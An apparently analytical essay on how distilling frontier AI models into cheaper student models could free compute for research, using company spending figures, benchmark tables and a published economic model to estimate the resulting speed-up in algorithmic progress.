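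Anthropic's spending suggests that it also protects compute for research. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its compute bill grew by $6.6 billion, and about 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use. Over the same period, the share of revenue left after serving costs rose from 12% to 85%, which would have been a good reason to give customers a larger share of the chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute, and these figures don't isolate the effect of distillation. They do show that a company can hold down the share of compute it spends on users while demand grows very fast.

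A company that rations tokens may lose customers to competitors. Selling more tokens can also help research in the long run. If elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises total revenue, so a rebound that takes chips away from research this year could pay for more chips next year. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of economic feedback in their model but expect it to work more slowly than feedback through better algorithms. They also note that investors, not customers, provide most of the money AI companies spend.

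### Turning spare chips into better models

A company can most directly use the freed chips for experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, about 90% of R&D compute went to work other than final training runs, so a company with 1.48 times as much research compute could test more ideas or test them at a larger scale. Larger tests are useful because small experiments can mislead researchers about what works in large models.

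Developers can also use the freed chips for RL, and small students can reduce the compute it needs. For each token of a rollout, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to write the token and 6N to train on it. A grader of the same size adds 2N to read it, for a total of 10N. A distilled grader a fifth of the size needs only 0.4N, which cuts the total by 16%. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so a student can't write the large model's rollouts, but it can propose tokens for the large model to check, as the draft models in *FastDraft* do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Developers could also use the freed compute for repeated cycles of search and distillation, which can make a model better than its teacher where a reliable verifier exists.

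Companies are also running more AI agents as research assistants. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. It doesn't give the starting share, so the new share could still be small. OpenAI also cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

A student that costs a fifth as much to run as its teacher would let a company run five times as many agents on the same budget, provided the student can do the work. OpenAI's internal tests of AI research skills suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

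| Model | Price per million output tokens | Overall research index | Debugging research systems | Writing chip-level code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 22.4 |

Terra costs half as much as Sol and does nearly as well overall. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol but scores almost two thirds lower on chip-level code. A company would probably use the cheaper models for routine work and Sol for the rest.

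The model of Cunningham and colleagues offers a way to compare the number of agents with their ability. It measures the total contribution of AI researchers as

K × e^(γ × ECI)

where K is the compute for running them, ECI is their score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and γ is roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Five times as many agents then contribute as much as the original number would with a score ln 5 / γ higher, which is 5 to 11 points. A student at a fifth of the cost is therefore worth using if it scores less than 5 to 11 points below its teacher. That is a large allowance, since 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year later. But γ rests on research from 2023, and the formula assumes that enough weak agents can always replace a strong one. If Luna can't find a bug at all, five copies of it won't help.

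### What limits the gain

The company still has to train its next teacher. In 2024, though, final training runs were not the main use of OpenAI's research compute. If final runs take 5% of all chips and other research takes 45%, the company can double its final runs by cutting other research by a ninth. OpenAI chose to use that compute for experiments instead, which suggests that knowing what to train was at least as important as having the chips to train it. The freed chips may also be spread across many data centers, which makes them more suitable for experiments and rollouts than for one large training run.

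A more serious limit is that the saving happens only once. After the switch, research compute is 1.48 times what it would have been, but it doesn't grow any faster. If the next teacher takes a lot of compute to serve and has no student, users will move to it and the advantage will shrink. If the company distills every generation into a student that needs a fifth of the compute, it keeps the 1.48-fold advantage but doesn't add to it. Research compute would keep growing faster only if each new student needed a smaller fraction of its teacher's compute than the last, or if more and more traffic moved to students. Even then the gain is limited, because a company that had used half its chips to serve users could only double its research compute if serving them took no compute. That is equivalent to about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

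Research also needs people, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the cost. With compute at two thirds of the cost, 1.48 times as much compute gives 1.48^(2/3) = 1.30 times as much research effort.

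To convert research effort into progress, they compare its growth with that of algorithmic efficiency. Both have roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has come with about the same percentage increase in efficiency. By this rule, 30% more effort eventually makes algorithms 30% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. When efficiency triples each year, that gain is also worth about three months of progress. Progress then returns to its earlier pace.

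The gain would be smaller if extra compute is of little use without more researchers to direct it. One attempt to measure how well compute and researchers can replace each other was inconclusive. Good training data may also be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the view that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which extra compute helps with only if models can generate useful data or build their own training tasks.

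### Catching up and moving the frontier

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a given level of ability, so it is a measure of catch-up progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates:

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages of development | 3.5× |
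| Ho (2026) | All stages of development | 10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of small models | 1.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5× |

None of them isolates distillation, which can distort such estimates. DeepSeek's 32B student took at most about 0.2% of the GPU-hours that had gone into V3 and R1. An estimate that counted only the student's fine-tuning would show the compute needed to reach its level falling by a factor of hundreds, but that reduction applies only to developers with access to the teacher and a pretrained student. A company at the frontier can't use the same shortcut to reach a level that no model has reached before.

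Distillation should also let followers put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs, because learning from a leader's models reduces the number of experiments they need. Denain and Wu's findings for MiniMax fit this prediction. Its share was more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale. But Anthropic has also accused Zhipu, whose share was close to OpenAI's. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is probably slightly too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

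For the leader, the question is whether a one-time gain in research compute can start a chain of further gains. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress speeds up without any growth in compute or staff. In their model, this happens when

return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

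They estimate the first factor at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring ability on Epoch's index. The second factor must then exceed about 0.15, so each extra point of ability has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a 16-point improvement since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, below the required 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

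A loop of this strength enlarges a one-time gain but does not sustain itself. If experiments on freed chips made algorithms 10% more efficient, ability would rise by about 0.6 points and research effort by about 5.5%, which would eventually improve algorithms by another 5.5%. Each further round would add a little over half as much as the one before, for a total gain of about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of ability on research to grow, and if it passed the threshold, each round would add more than the last. Distillation could then bring the acceleration forward a little, by freeing chips for experiments and supplying cheap agents, but would not cause it.

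Companies that rely on distillation may benefit less from AI systems that build their own successors. The Economist article in Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories think such systems may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that these companies won't have. A company that copies results gets the improved model, but not the software, experiments and experience that would let its own models produce the next improvement.

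### If the supply of chips stopped

The fixed-stock model describes a halt in chip supply better than it describes the present. Research compute now grows severalfold a year, so a company could get a 1.48-fold increase by waiting three months. Without new chips, waiting would no longer provide that increase, and more efficient serving would be one of the few ways left to get more research compute. Even then, a series of better students could at most double the research compute of the company in the example.

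Pressure from users would also be stronger, because demand would keep rising as models improved while the number of chips stayed the same. Each chip would then earn more by serving customers. The extra revenue couldn't increase the world's supply of chips, but a rich company could still outbid others for existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably held outside the leading developers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic already rents chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month. A leading developer could therefore keep adding chips for a while after the world's supply had stopped growing.

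How much the freed chips would achieve depends on whether better algorithms need larger training runs. If they work equally well at any scale, a company can keep improving its models with the chips it has, and more experiments help it do so faster. But the work by Gundlach and colleagues on pretraining indicates that many improvements pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

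ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the compute used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms make no difference, and ability stays at T² until T rises. If the company in the example spread its freed chips evenly over all its research, final training runs would grow 1.48-fold, and this limit would rise by a factor of 1.48² ≈ 2.2. It would then stay there until the company found more chips or took some from its experiments.
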